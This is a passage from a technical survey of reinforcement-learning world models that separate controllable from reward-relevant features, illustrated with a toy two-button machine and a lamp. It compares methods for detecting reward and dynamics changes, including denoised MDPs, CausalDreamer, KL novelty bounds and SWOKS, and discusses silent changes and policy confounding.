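Something similar may explain a failure that Wang and colleagues found when they tested TIA on Reacher Easy, in which a robot arm must reach a randomly placed ball. The reward depends on the distance between the two. When the background was a video, TIA put the arm's position in the distractor model and the background in the task model. The arm's position is little help in predicting the distance without the ball's position, so the adversarial loss does little to prevent this mistake. Wang and colleagues also point out that TIA's loss does nothing to keep things the agent can control out of the distractor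 model.

### Four kinds of information

Denoised MDPs, the alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, sort features by whether the agent can control them as well as by whether they affect reward. Their main test environment is a modified version of RoboDesk, a simulated desk with a robot arm. Pressing a green button turns the picture on a nearby television greener, and the reward rises with the greenness of the screen. The environment contains all four combinations:

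| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Arm, green button, desk light, green hue of the screen | Blocks and other movable objects |
| Uncontrollable | Video on the television, noise in the button sensor | Flickering room lights, shaky camera |

The model has three latent variables. The first, x, responds to the agent's actions, and the policy reads only this one. The second, y, evolves by itself, without influence from the actions or from x. The third, z, may respond to everything, including the actions, but affects no other latent variable and no reward. All three help to produce the image. The reward is a sum of two parts:

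r = r_x(x) + r_y(y)

A single decoder produces the image from all the latent variables, whereas TIA blends two images through a mask. The mask works well for a robot in front of a moving background, but a shaking camera moves both, so no division of the pixels can isolate the shake.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues mostly used a simpler version with only x and y. It removes uncontrollable features but keeps controllable ones that don't matter, such as the blocks. The version with z took longer to train and sometimes performed worse.

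### When can an uncontrollable feature be dropped?

The video on the television changes the reward, yet the policy can do without it. This is safe because of the sum in the reward equation. Let G_x and G_y be the discounted totals of the two parts. The expected return of a policy is then

E[G] = E[G_x] + E[G_y]

The agent cannot influence y, so the second term is the same for every policy, and a policy that maximises the first term also maximises the total. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a version of this result for tasks of fixed length. Dropping y itself, and not just its share of the reward, also requires that y not affect x.

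An uncontrollable feature may therefore be dropped if it evolves by itself, does not affect x, and has a purely additive effect on reward. Under the machine's old rule, the lamp meets all three conditions. Its colour is an independent coin flip, it changes neither the shape nor the press, and it contributes nothing to the reward. The lamp could still be dropped if every red round added 0.2 to the reward whichever button the agent pressed, because only a reward model would then need the lamp, not the policy.

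After the change the lamp still evolves by itself, but its effect on the expected reward is no longer additive:

| Shape and press | Green lamp | Red lamp | Effect of switching to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, left | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Square, right | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Circle, left | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Circle, right | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

An additive term r_y(lamp) would require the last column to have the same number in every row. The best additive fit to random presses predicts 0.5 in all eight cases, so it can't help choose a button.

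An agent with a fixed habit would not find this out. It always presses left on squares and right on circles, so it sees only the first and last rows, and in both of them a red lamp lowers the reward by 0.8. A model with the lamp in y can fit this data perfectly by assuming that red lowers the reward by 0.8 whichever button the agent presses. Its reward predictions would be accurate and its policy would not change. Only rounds in which the agent presses the other button contradict this additive assumption.

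The shape is also uncontrollable, but it belongs in x even under the old rule, because its effect on reward depends on the button. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they say that a driver cannot ignore traffic lights. They also say, more briefly, that the best actions depend only on information that is both controllable and relevant to reward, which is easy to misread as meaning that x can leave out the shape.

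Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, dispute that statement. They argue that a driver cannot control the weather or the surrounding traffic but must respond to both. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "controllable", which they use only for variables that the previous action directly affects. Their model, IFactor, was tested on a pole balanced on a cart. It classed the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because a push moves the cart one step before it moves the pole. Balancing the pole requires knowing its angle, and a correctly fitted denoised MDP would keep the angle because it responds to x and so cannot belong to y.

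Liu and colleagues also object, regardless of definitions, that assuming independent latent processes is too restrictive for many environments. IFactor lets the controllable and uncontrollable parts of the task influence each other, and its policy uses both. On RoboDesk, they retrained policies on different parts of IFactor's latent state. The policy that used both reward-relevant parts did best, ahead of one that used only the controllable part and one that used everything. IFactor as a whole performed about as well as a denoised MDP on RoboDesk and better on the simulated robots.

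### Keeping x small

The three-part structure doesn't determine the split by itself. A model that puts the entire scene in x and leaves y and z empty satisfies it too. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the mutual information between x and the observations, which measures how much x reveals about them once the actions are known. In practice this means giving extra weight to one term that the loss already contains:

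loss = reconstruction + α·(K_x + β·K_y + β·K_z)

Each K is the dynamics error of one latent variable, and it grows when that variable encodes new information from the image. With β below 1, information is penalized less in y or z than in x, so training moves it out of x unless the structure requires it there.

A fair coin flip determines the lamp's colour, so no model can predict it, and storing it adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the corresponding K. On RoboDesk, Wang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1/8. With those values, the penalty for storing the lamp's colour is 1.39 in x and 0.17 in y.

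This result would reverse in a world as small as the machine, because training penalizes K_x only above 3 units, a threshold the method takes from Dreamer. Shape and lamp together need only 1.39 units, so x could store both without penalty, whereas storing the lamp in y would still add a penalty of 0.17. A camera image of a robot has far more to store and can exceed the threshold, but the example shows that whether the lamp is stored in x or y depends on training settings as well as on the theory.

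### Results for denoised MDPs

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks, first without distractors and then with three kinds of disturbance. These are average returns over the three tasks, with five runs each:

| Condition | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 849 | 770 | 801 |
| Video background | 228 | 407 | 598 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 212 | 261 | 563 |
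| Video and shaking camera | 99 | 152 | 254 |

DBC scored between 68 and 297 in the same conditions. Only CURL beat the denoised MDP under a shaking camera, with a score of 390. CURL trains on randomly cropped images, which prepares it for images that shift. Without distractors, Dreamer, which uses a single latent state, did best.

The noisy sensor comes closest to testing the additive assumption. The environment computed the reward from a sensor reading that changed with the brightness of a patch of the background video, so an uncontrollable feature affected the reward directly. TIA can't put such a feature in its distractor model, which must be free of reward information, but the denoised MDP can put it in y. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is not perfectly additive, because the reading passes through a non-linear function, but they expect a sum to be a good approximation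 in most cases. Unlike the lamp, no background feature in their tests changes which action is best.

On RoboDesk, the denoised MDP generally outperformed the other methods. When Wang and colleagues decoded its latent variables x and y separately, x tracked the arm, the button, the desk light and the greenness of the screen, while y tracked the video, the lighting and the camera. TIA's distractor model captured none of the noise. However, *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later reported high variance and moderate performance for denoised MDPs in distracting environments.

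### CausalDreamer

TIA and denoised MDPs learn their split from scratch, together with the rest of the model. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds a split to a world model that has already been trained, a 350-million-parameter model built like Dreamer 4. The model's tokenizer, which compresses video frames into latent vectors, learned by reconstruction and never received actions or rewards. *CausalDreamer* leaves the tokenizer unchanged and trains four small networks to re-encode its output into four groups, one for each combination of controllability and reward relevance.

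Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action. A reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups, and a decoder must recover the tokenizer's output from all four. The original dynamics model then learns to predict the new representation. The design does not need the additive assumption, because the reward predictor uses both reward-relevant groups together and can represent an effect that depends on both controllable and uncontrollable features. In the machine, the shape would belong in the uncontrollable, reward-relevant group under either rule, and the lamp would belong there after the change.

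To test the separation, Jha and colleagues rendered the same simulated episodes twice with different backgrounds. The robot's movements and the rewards were identical, so any difference in the representation came from the background. The two reward-irrelevant groups contained 79% of that difference when the task was catching a ball in a cup, and 74% when it was turning an object with a finger. The corresponding half of the tokenizer's original output contained 44% and 46%, close to an even split.

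So about a quarter of the change still reached the groups that are supposed to ignore it. The test also shows only that an irrelevant change mostly stays out of the relevant groups, not that relevant information stays out of the irrelevant ones. CausalDreamer has no counterpart to TIA's adversarial loss, and Jha and colleagues name this as a limitation.

The agent plans by imagining sequences of actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the results were:

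| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

CausalDreamer did better on the two altered tasks with a new background and the one with a new object, but worse on all three with a new maze layout. Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests, and both models remain far from expert performance.

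CausalDreamer's planner uses reward predictions from the dynamics model, which reads all four groups. This is the most important detail for the lamp, because information that CausalDreamer labels irrelevant can still influence the agent's actions. TIA and denoised MDPs prevent that influence.

### TaskSense

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, apply the filter earlier, to the image itself. Their system extends DreamerV3 with an attention mask that divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and gives each patch a value between 0 and 1. At each step:

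1. A small network computes the mask from the previous latent state, before the new image has any influence.
2. The system multiplies the image by the mask, which darkens the patches with low values.
3. The encoder receives the darkened image along with the mask, so it can distinguish a dark object from a suppressed one.
4. The decoder reconstructs only the darkened image.

Two losses shape the mask. A sparsity penalty pushes its values down everywhere. An inverse dynamics loss trains the model to infer the agent's action from the change between successive encoded images, so the mask must leave visible whatever reveals the action. Without the inverse dynamics loss, attention became diffuse and performance fell.

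Islam and Huber compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. With a different natural image behind the robot at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 397, and TaskSense scored higher on all six tasks. With plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 777. Islam and Huber describe the plain results as matching, which is fair for four of the tasks, but TaskSense scored 474 against DreamerV3's 724 on Walker Run and 755 against 885 on Cheetah Run. On the cheetah, the mask concentrated on the legs and suppressed the torso as well as the background. This may have removed something useful, but Islam and Huber did not test whether that explains the lower score.

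The method's stated assumption is that features that reveal the agent's actions are also the ones that matter for the task. Under the machine's old rule, the lamp reveals nothing about the agent's press and does not help to predict the reward. If the lamp sits in its own patch, only the sparsity penalty acts on that patch, pushing it towards darkness. The push is weak, since attending fully to one patch of 64 adds only about 0.0016 to the loss. A patch that contains both the shape and the lamp would stay bright, because the mask selects places rather than features.

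### Where the lamp ends up

If training works as intended, each method leaves the lamp in a different place under the old rule:

| Method | Place of the lamp | What guides action |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation filter | Nowhere: red and green share one code | The shared code |
| TIA | Distractor state s⁻ | s⁺ only |
| Denoised MDP | y, or possibly z | x only |
| CausalDreamer | Mostly the reward-irrelevant groups | All four groups |
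| TaskSense | Darkened in the image before encoding | The code of the darkened image |

*CF-JEPA* (2026) splits its latent state by controllability alone, without reconstructing images, and plans with the controllable part. Applied strictly to the machine, that criterion would set aside the shape as well as the lamp. *StarWM* (2026) filters with attention, and the objective the designer chooses determines what counts as relevant.

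A distractor branch can help the agent notice or recover the lamp later only if the branch stores the lamp, and it might not store a very small one. TIA's reconstruction loss is half the squared error of each pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a model that doesn't know whether a pixel is red or green does best to guess halfway between them, which adds 0.25 per pixel to the loss. Storing the colour adds 0.69 if the dynamics error has a weight of 1. By the joint reconstruction loss alone, storing the colour therefore lowers the total loss only if the lamp covers at least three pixels. The extra reconstruction loss on the distractor model lowers this threshold, and a blurry decoder raises it.

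## What does the agent see when an ignored feature becomes decisive?

To an agent that records only shape, button and reward, the changed two-button machine looks exactly like one that gives rewards at random, with probability 0.5 on every press. The agent can tell that something has changed, because it used to receive 0.9 per round, but it cannot tell whether a better policy exists. The raw observations still include the lamp, so they can be used to find out.

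### Two machines with the same record

No agent can average more than 0.5 per round on a broken machine that pays with probability 0.5 on every press, whatever the shape, lamp or button. On the changed machine, an agent that sees both the shape and the lamp can average 0.9.

An agent without the lamp cannot tell these two machines apart. Let H stand for everything it recorded in earlier rounds. On the changed machine, the probability that its next press pays is

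P(pay | H, shape, button) = ½·P(pay | green, shape, button) + ½·P(pay | red, shape, button)

Each ½ is the probability of that lamp colour. The colour is a fresh coin flip, so H and the shape carry no information about it. The button carries none either, because the agent chooses it without access to the lamp. For any shape and button, one of the other two probabilities is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, so the result is always 0.5.

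The broken machine also pays with probability 0.5 after every history, so under any policy that cannot observe the lamp, both machines produce any given record with the same probability. No statistical test on these records can do better than guessing which machine produced them, even if the agent collects a longer record or explores differently.

Aliasing therefore looks like noise. Under the old rule, the reward for a given shape and button had a variance of 0.09. Without the lamp, the variance is now 0.25. The machine's own randomness contributes 0.09 and the lamp contributes 0.16, but a model that lacks the lamp cannot separate the two. Some agents train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that there is more to learn. Here all the models would come to predict 0.5, and the disagreement would disappear.

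Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a closely similar situation. One corner of a small image shows a random bit, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if its action matches the bit. Encoders trained to predict their own next latent state dropped the bit, and a probe recovered it with an accuracy of only 0.51. To an agent that relies on such an encoder, every action appears to earn the reward half the time, even though the bit is visible in the image and determines which action is rewarded. The rule never changes during the experiment, so the results show aliasing, where situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent, but not what happens when the aliasing begins.

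### What the raw observations add

Deep Bisimulation for Control stores raw images in its replay buffer, so the agent's data can still include the lamp after the encoder has dropped it. Suppose the agent keeps its old habit and someone sorts the stored rounds by lamp colour. The changed machine pays in 90% of green rounds and 10% of red rounds, while the broken machine pays in 50% of each.

The strength of this evidence can be measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by about 2.72. If the agent is on the changed machine, each round provides on average

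0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

in favour of the changed machine over the broken one. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, so the comparison takes about 19 rounds. Without the lamp, each round provides 0 nats.

This calculation assumes that the agent already knows to sort by the lamp. Finding the right feature among many is harder. The raw observations also help only if they contain the deciding feature. If a switch inside the casing reversed the buttons, the pictures would show no pattern, and the agent might wrongly conclude that the machine was broken.

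### Reward error rises, observation error does not

Observation error need not rise, even in a model that reconstructs the whole image. The lamp's two colours are still equally likely, as they were before the change, so a good model's average error on the colour is 0.69 nats under either rule. The shape also behaves as before, and the images are no harder to reconstruct, so only the reward prediction fails.

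The size and duration of that failure depend on what the reward predictor can read. This table gives its average error in nats (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual reward), assuming ideal training and an agent that keeps its old habit:

| Input to the reward predictor | Before the change | Just after | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
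| Shape and lamp, with their effects added | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Shape and lamp, in any combination | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.33 |

When the model has only the shape, retraining teaches it to predict 0.5, and its error settles at a new, higher level. An alarm that compares each error with a recent average will then stop going off. The middle row corresponds to a denoised MDP that puts the lamp in its uncontrollable part. This model can fit the rewards of the old habit perfectly, so its error returns to the old level while the agent still earns 0.5.

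The dynamics error may rise for a different reason some time after the rule changes. If retraining brings the lamp into the latent state, the model has one more coin flip to predict, which can add up to 0.69 nats to the error. This rise would be a sign of recovery.

The same problem occurs in supervised learning, where a model predicts an outcome from inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the input distribution, from real drift, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. Without outcome data, a detector can find virtual drift or a mixture of the two, but not real drift alone. If the reward is treated as the outcome, the lamp's reversal is real drift alone.

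*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested change detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 samples, with the change halfway through. A detector that compared only the inputs detected a shift in their distribution after 1,000 samples, but it missed every change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes. Oda's own monitor trains two classifiers to distinguish an old window of data from a recent one. The first uses only the inputs, while the second also uses the outcomes. If the outcomes make the windows easier to distinguish, the rule has changed. In 40 runs, the monitor missed no changes and raised no false alarms, with delays of 500 to 1,650 samples. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 samples, the monitor detected rule changes 1,000 samples later.

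Oda recommends retraining when the monitor reports real drift. That report would be correct for a record of shapes, buttons and rewards, because the reward for each press has changed. But retraining on the same record would only produce a model that predicts 0.5 for everything.

### When the dynamics change instead

If the ignored feature starts to affect how relevant things move, the latent prediction error can rise even though the feature is missing from the latent state. The original machine cannot illustrate this, because its next shape was already unpredictable. Suppose instead that the shape used to repeat from one round to the next with probability 0.9, and that a red lamp now makes it switch with probability 0.9. Averaged over the lamp, the shape now repeats half the time. If the model still predicts a repeat with probability 0.9, its average error on the next shape rises from 0.33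 to 1.20 nats. The reward does not fall, because the agent sees each shape before it presses.

The agent still cannot identify the cause from its latent states, where a shape controlled by an unseen lamp looks the same as one that has become random.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* uses this kind of signal. Every 100 frames, its detector measures how many standard deviations the current dynamics error lies above the average of 100 recent values. It subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes 8. This procedure, called CUSUM, responds to a sustained rise rather than to isolated spikes. Using a recent average also prevents false alarms from the slow drift in error while the agent is still learning.

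The test suddenly doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot. In three runs, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames (2 to 10 readings) after the change, with no false alarms beforehand. The same detector would have nothing to accumulate after the lamp's reversal, because the dynamics error stays the same.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) also builds on DreamerV3 but monitors the reward error as well. The agent predicts 15 steps ahead and later compares the predictions with what happened. It starts retraining if the average observation error or the average reward error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. Domberg and Schildbach track both because reward can be sparse or delayed, while observation error does not show how a change affects the task.

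One of their tests comes close to separating the two signals. They put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, which reduced its grip. Reward fell by about 20%, but the observation error averaged over all measured variables stayed low. The average hid a clear peak in the error for one variable, the car's rate of turning. If only the reward rule changed, no variable would show such a peak. They did not test that case, since all their tests changed the dynamics.

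### How long does it take to notice?

The following estimates are approximations calculated from the machine's rules, not experimental results. Suppose the agent keeps its old habit and compares two hypotheses: that its presses still pay with probability 0.9, or that they now pay with probability 0.5. Each win multiplies the odds of a change by 0.5/0.9, and each loss multiplies them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. After the change, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average evidence per round is

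½·ln(0.5/0.9) + ½·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 therefore takes about 14 rounds, during which the agent loses between five and six units of reward. The time varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 8 rounds. The fastest possible detection takes five losses in a row.

The estimate is optimistic in two ways. The agent would have to estimate the new probability, since it would not know in advance that it is 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the agent initially considers a change as likely as no change. If it considered a change 1,000 times less likely, the first 14 rounds would only bring it to even odds, and it would need about 14 more.

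The agent must also compare each reward with the prediction for that press. An agent that presses at random earns an average of 0.5 per round before and after the change, so its total reward doesn't reveal the change. But its average reward for a correct press falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and its average reward for a wrong press rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Each press of either kind provides an average of 0.51 nats of evidence against the old prediction.

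Detection becomes much slower if the lamp is rarely red. With red in 1% of rounds, the old habit pays 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, and the evidence falls to about 0.00035 nats per round. The table compares an agent that does not record the lamp with one that does and tests for the reversal directly:

| Share of red rounds | Average pay after the change | Rounds to 1,000 to 1, lamp not recorded | Rounds to 1,000 to 1, lamp recorded |
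|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 14 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 235 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.892 | about 20,000 | about 400 |

In the last case, the agent that records the lamp needs about four red rounds to notice the change, because it expects a reward in 90% of red rounds and now gets one in only 10%. The agent that doesn't record it averages the same losses over all its rounds, so they are hard to tell from ordinary bad luck. It notices only after about 200 red rounds, having lost about 160 units of reward. When red rounds are a small share of all rounds, making them ten times rarer means the first agent takes about ten times longer to notice and the second up to a hundred times longer.

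When the second agent finally notices, its record is still ambiguous because it also fits a slightly worn machine that rewards correct presses with probability 0.892 and wrong ones with probability 0.108.

A fixed alarm threshold has the same problem. Suppose we apply Domberg and Schildbach's rule to windows of 15 independent rounds, with a constant reward prediction of 0.9. Five or more losses in a window then trigger an alarm. This happens in 1.3% of windows before the reversal. After the reversal, it happens in 94% of windows if half the rounds are red, but in only 1.7% if 1% are red, which is hard to distinguish from the usual rate of false alarms.

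### A novelty detector for world models

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, wanted a detector that needs no threshold chosen in advance, since choosing one requires some idea of what will change. They use DreamerV2, which combines the memory h of earlier steps with the current image x to form a latent state z. Their novelty score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's distribution over z with the image and its distribution without it:

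score = KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

The score is high when the image shows something that the memory did not predict. The detector reports a novelty when the score exceeds this bound, in which h₀ is an empty memory:

bound = KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀) ] − KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x) ]

The first term measures how far the model's estimate is from the full latent state when it has neither memory nor image. The second measures the same distance when it has only the image. The bound is therefore the amount by which the image alone improves the estimate. In a familiar environment, the model predicts the next latent state well from memory, and the score stays below the bound. An unexpected image raises the score and can also lower the bound.

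Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in unchanged environments, then introduced a change and let the agents act without further training. They used the grid world MiniGrid, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite. For comparison, they ran RIQN, an earlier detector that uses an ensemble of predictive models and CUSUM. The table gives some of their results as the average delay in time steps, followed by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a novel step scores higher than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

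| Change | KL bound: delay, AUC | RIQN: delay, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: movement controls reversed | at most 0.01, 0.99 | 2.3, 0.89 |
| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.11, 0.73 | at most 0.01, 0.76 |
| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | at most 0.01, at least 0.99 | 2.9, 0.94 |
| Boxing (Atari): one arm disabled | 52.6, 0.71 | 347.5, 0.51 |
| Walker: high friction | 5.9, at least 0.99 | 13.6, 0.72 |
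| Cart-pole: heavier pole | 51.9, 0.80 | 6.2, 0.92 |
| Quadruped: high joint damping | 112.9, 0.51 | 103.0, 0.49 |

The KL bound's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's was 17% to 43% on the Atari games, 52% on MiniGrid, and 68% on the cart-pole, which makes its short delay on the cart-pole less impressive. The KL bound did best when the image or the effect of an action changed abruptly. Neither method could reliably distinguish the quadruped with stiffer joints from the normal one.

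All these changes affected what the agent saw or how things moved. Zollicoffer and colleagues left out methods based on detecting a fall in reward. They argue that in a dangerous environment the reward may fall too late, that sparse rewards delay detection further, and that the agent may attribute the fall to the wrong cause. These are good reasons to look for earlier signals, but when the lamp reverses the buttons, there is no signal before the reward falls.

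Neither the score nor the bound includes the reward, so the detector could not detect this reversal even if the latent state contained the lamp. In an ideal model that encodes only the shape, the score and the bound are both 0.69 nats in every round, before and after the rule changes. If the model also encodes the lamp, both stay at 1.39 nats. An Atari game that displays the player's points on the screen might show a changed reward in its images, but the machine has no such display.

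The detector could register the change in dynamics without representing the lamp in its latent state. In the version of the machine where shapes usually repeat, the bound is 0.69 nats. The score is 0.11 when the shape repeats and 2.30 when it switches, so every switch triggers an alarm. The change would raise the share of rounds with an alarm from 10% to 50%. Even before the change, the bound treats ordinary random switches as novel, so it works best where a well-trained model can predict almost everything.

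In the remaining kind of relevance change, pressing both buttons at once earns a reward when the lamp is red. The detector would miss this change because the agent never presses both. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes an equivalent case, in which a fault in an unused part of a robot does not change the agent's data.

Zollicoffer and colleagues came closest to changing the reward in a MiniGrid test with a disabled goal. They counted a detection as correct if it concerned contact with the false goal, and the KL bound had an accuracy of 0.49. Many alarms came from an unrelated view of the other side of a door, which was rare in the model's training data because the agent had always passed through in one direction. After they trained the agent from both sides, accuracy rose to 0.91. Even this test probably changed more than the reward, since reaching a working goal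 also completes the task.

### Detectors that include reward

The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) separates changes of reward or goal from changes of dynamics and observation. Detectors need to make the same distinction. For example, a symbolic method in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) raises an alarm when state transitions repeatedly violate learned rules, so it would not respond if only the rewards changed.

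Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024) did test changes of reward alone in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. They note that observations gathered under a random policy cannot reveal such a change. Their method, SWOKS, therefore combines each step's latent features, action and reward into one data point, and gives the reward extra weight so that the many latent features do not outweigh it. SWOKS measures the distance between recent and older batches of these points, then tests whether the distances have grown.

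The experiment used a branching maze with four tasks that had the same observations and transitions but different rewards. The agent went through the sequence of tasks twice, in five runs. SWOKS appeared to learn all four, while a comparison method without change detection could not maintain its performance. The result depended on a setting meant to prevent false alarms by making the change-detection test less sensitive. With this setting at its normal value of 1.1, SWOKS told the tasks apart, but at 1.4 it mistook the other three for the first.

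SWOKS could detect the lamp's reversal from shape, button and reward, because the reversal changes their joint distribution. But it could not distinguish the changed machine from the broken one if its data points did not include the lamp. The maze tasks did not raise this problem, because they differed in what the agent had to do, not in which previously discarded feature it had to see.

More recent work also monitors reward. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a change-detection method as suitable for monitoring reward streams, which are available during operation but often noisy. If the method detects a change in reward, the agents should treat their past experience with caution. *DARLING* (2026) keeps separate reward and transition histories for each combination of state, action and time step, and regularly forces the agent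 to try random actions to keep the histories up to date.

Keeping separate histories makes the change detectable even when the agent presses at random and its total reward stays the same. What the histories show about the lamp depends on how the designer defines a state. If the state is only the shape, the payout for all four combinations of shape and button changes to 0.5. *DARLING* would then restart its learning algorithm, which would find nothing better than 0.5. If the state includes the lamp, there are eight combinations, and the payout changes only for the four with a red lamp.

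## Which changes go unnoticed because the agent never tests them?

A relevance change is silent if it causes no prediction error because the agent's behaviour never tests it. Detecting a change requires at least some rounds to turn out differently than before, and a silent change produces none. The old and new rules agree wherever the agent goes:

p_new(s′, r | s, a) = p_old(s′, r | s, a)

for every state s that the agent visits and every action a that it might take there. The agent's record then has the same probability under both rules, so no statistical test on it can reveal the change, even if the latent state contains every feature. Whether a change is silent depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the rules. The lamp's reversal is never silent in the two-button machine, because every press in a red round tests it.

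### A third button

Suppose the machine has a third button that has always paid 0. After the change, it pays 5 when the lamp is red and still pays 0 when the lamp is green. The other two buttons pay as before, and the shape alone determines which of them is correct. An agent that never presses the third button keeps earning 0.9 per round, and its predictions stay as accurate as before. If it pressed the third button in red rounds and kept choosing between the other two by shape in green rounds, it would average ½ × 5 + ½ × 0.9 = 2.95 per round.

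Random presses can expose the change, but slowly. If the agent picks one of the three buttons at random in 1% of rounds, it presses the third button about once in 300 rounds. The lamp is red half the time, so a press yields a reward of 5 about once in 600 rounds. Over 600 rounds, the agent misses about 1,200 units of reward, and it has a 5% chance of waiting 1,800 rounds or more for its first reward of 5.

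A single payoff may not change the agent's behaviour. After 30,000 rounds under the old rule, it has pressed the third button about 100 times and earned nothing. If it judges the button by the average of all its presses, a payoff of 5 raises that average only to about 0.05, far below the 0.9 it earns elsewhere. This table shows how long the average takes to pass 0.9, assuming typical luck:

| | Agent that ignores the lamp | Agent that records the lamp |
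|---|---|---|
| Old presses that paid 0 | 100 | 50 in red rounds |
| New presses needed | 57 | 11 in red rounds |
| Rounds needed | about 17,000 | about 6,600 |
| Best average pay afterwards | 2.5 | 2.95 |

The agent that ignores the lamp can only attribute the difference between payoffs of 5 and 0 to luck. It still ends up better off, because pressing the third button every round yields an average of 2.5.

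This would not happen if the third button also took away 5 in green rounds. The button's average reward over all rounds would then be 0, and an agent that ignores the lamp would be right to avoid it, no matter how many times it had tried it. An agent that records the lamp could still average 2.95. Exploration therefore helps only if the agent represents the feature that explains the results.

### How ignoring a feature limits the evidence

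In this last version of the machine, ignoring the lamp makes the third button look worthless, so the agent avoids it. The agent's data then contain few presses of the only button whose reward depends on the lamp, so training is unlikely to put the lamp back into the latent state. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. An agent's current policy determines which states and outcomes it encounters, so a failure of exploration or representation can limit the evidence it later has to adapt with.

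A habit can even make an agent ignore a feature that has mattered all along. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. Its main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A green or purple signal indicates the correct goal. Reaching that goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

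Once the agent has learned the shortest routes, it goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal. This works only while the agent stays on its usual routes. When Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a maze with ice in the middle, the agents slipped from one route to the other and could no longer choose the correct goal.

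The formal account distinguishes observing a situation from creating it by intervention. If an observer sees the agent at the green goal under its usual policy, the reward must be +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent there instead, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. A policy confounds a representation when predictions based on observation differ from predictions about an intervention.

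Suau and colleagues also define a representation that has to predict rewards and transitions correctly only in the states a policy visits and for the actions it takes there. Such a representation never needs more features than one that is correct everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. The definition of a silent change is restricted to the same states and actions. In the icy maze, however, the reward rule doesn't change. The signal was relevant from the beginning, but the agent's own behaviour made it look redundant.

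### Experiments on policy confounding

Suau and colleagues used two more small grid worlds. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. It cannot see whether it has the key, but in training it always has the key by the time it nears the door. The test starts the agent near the door without the key. The problem can also arise in tasks that don't require memory. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step, but its usual route never enters the bottom row, so it can ignore which row it is in. The test blocks that route and forces the agent into the bottom row.

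One experiment compared two standard learning methods, PPO and DQN, with ten random seeds each. PPO learns only from data gathered under its current policy, while DQN learns from a replay buffer that also holds data from earlier policies. In all three worlds, PPO's return in the altered version first rose and then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN still performed optimally in both versions long after it had found the best policy.

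DQN's advantage depended on the size of its buffer. It handled the ice when the buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but its performance declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000. The small buffer soon contained little besides experiences from the agent's most recent behavior. DQN with the small buffer could still handle the ice if it kept exploring by choosing random actions 10% of the time, and PPO could if random actions replaced 20% of its own. In Key2Door, however, random noise did not remove the misleading correlation.

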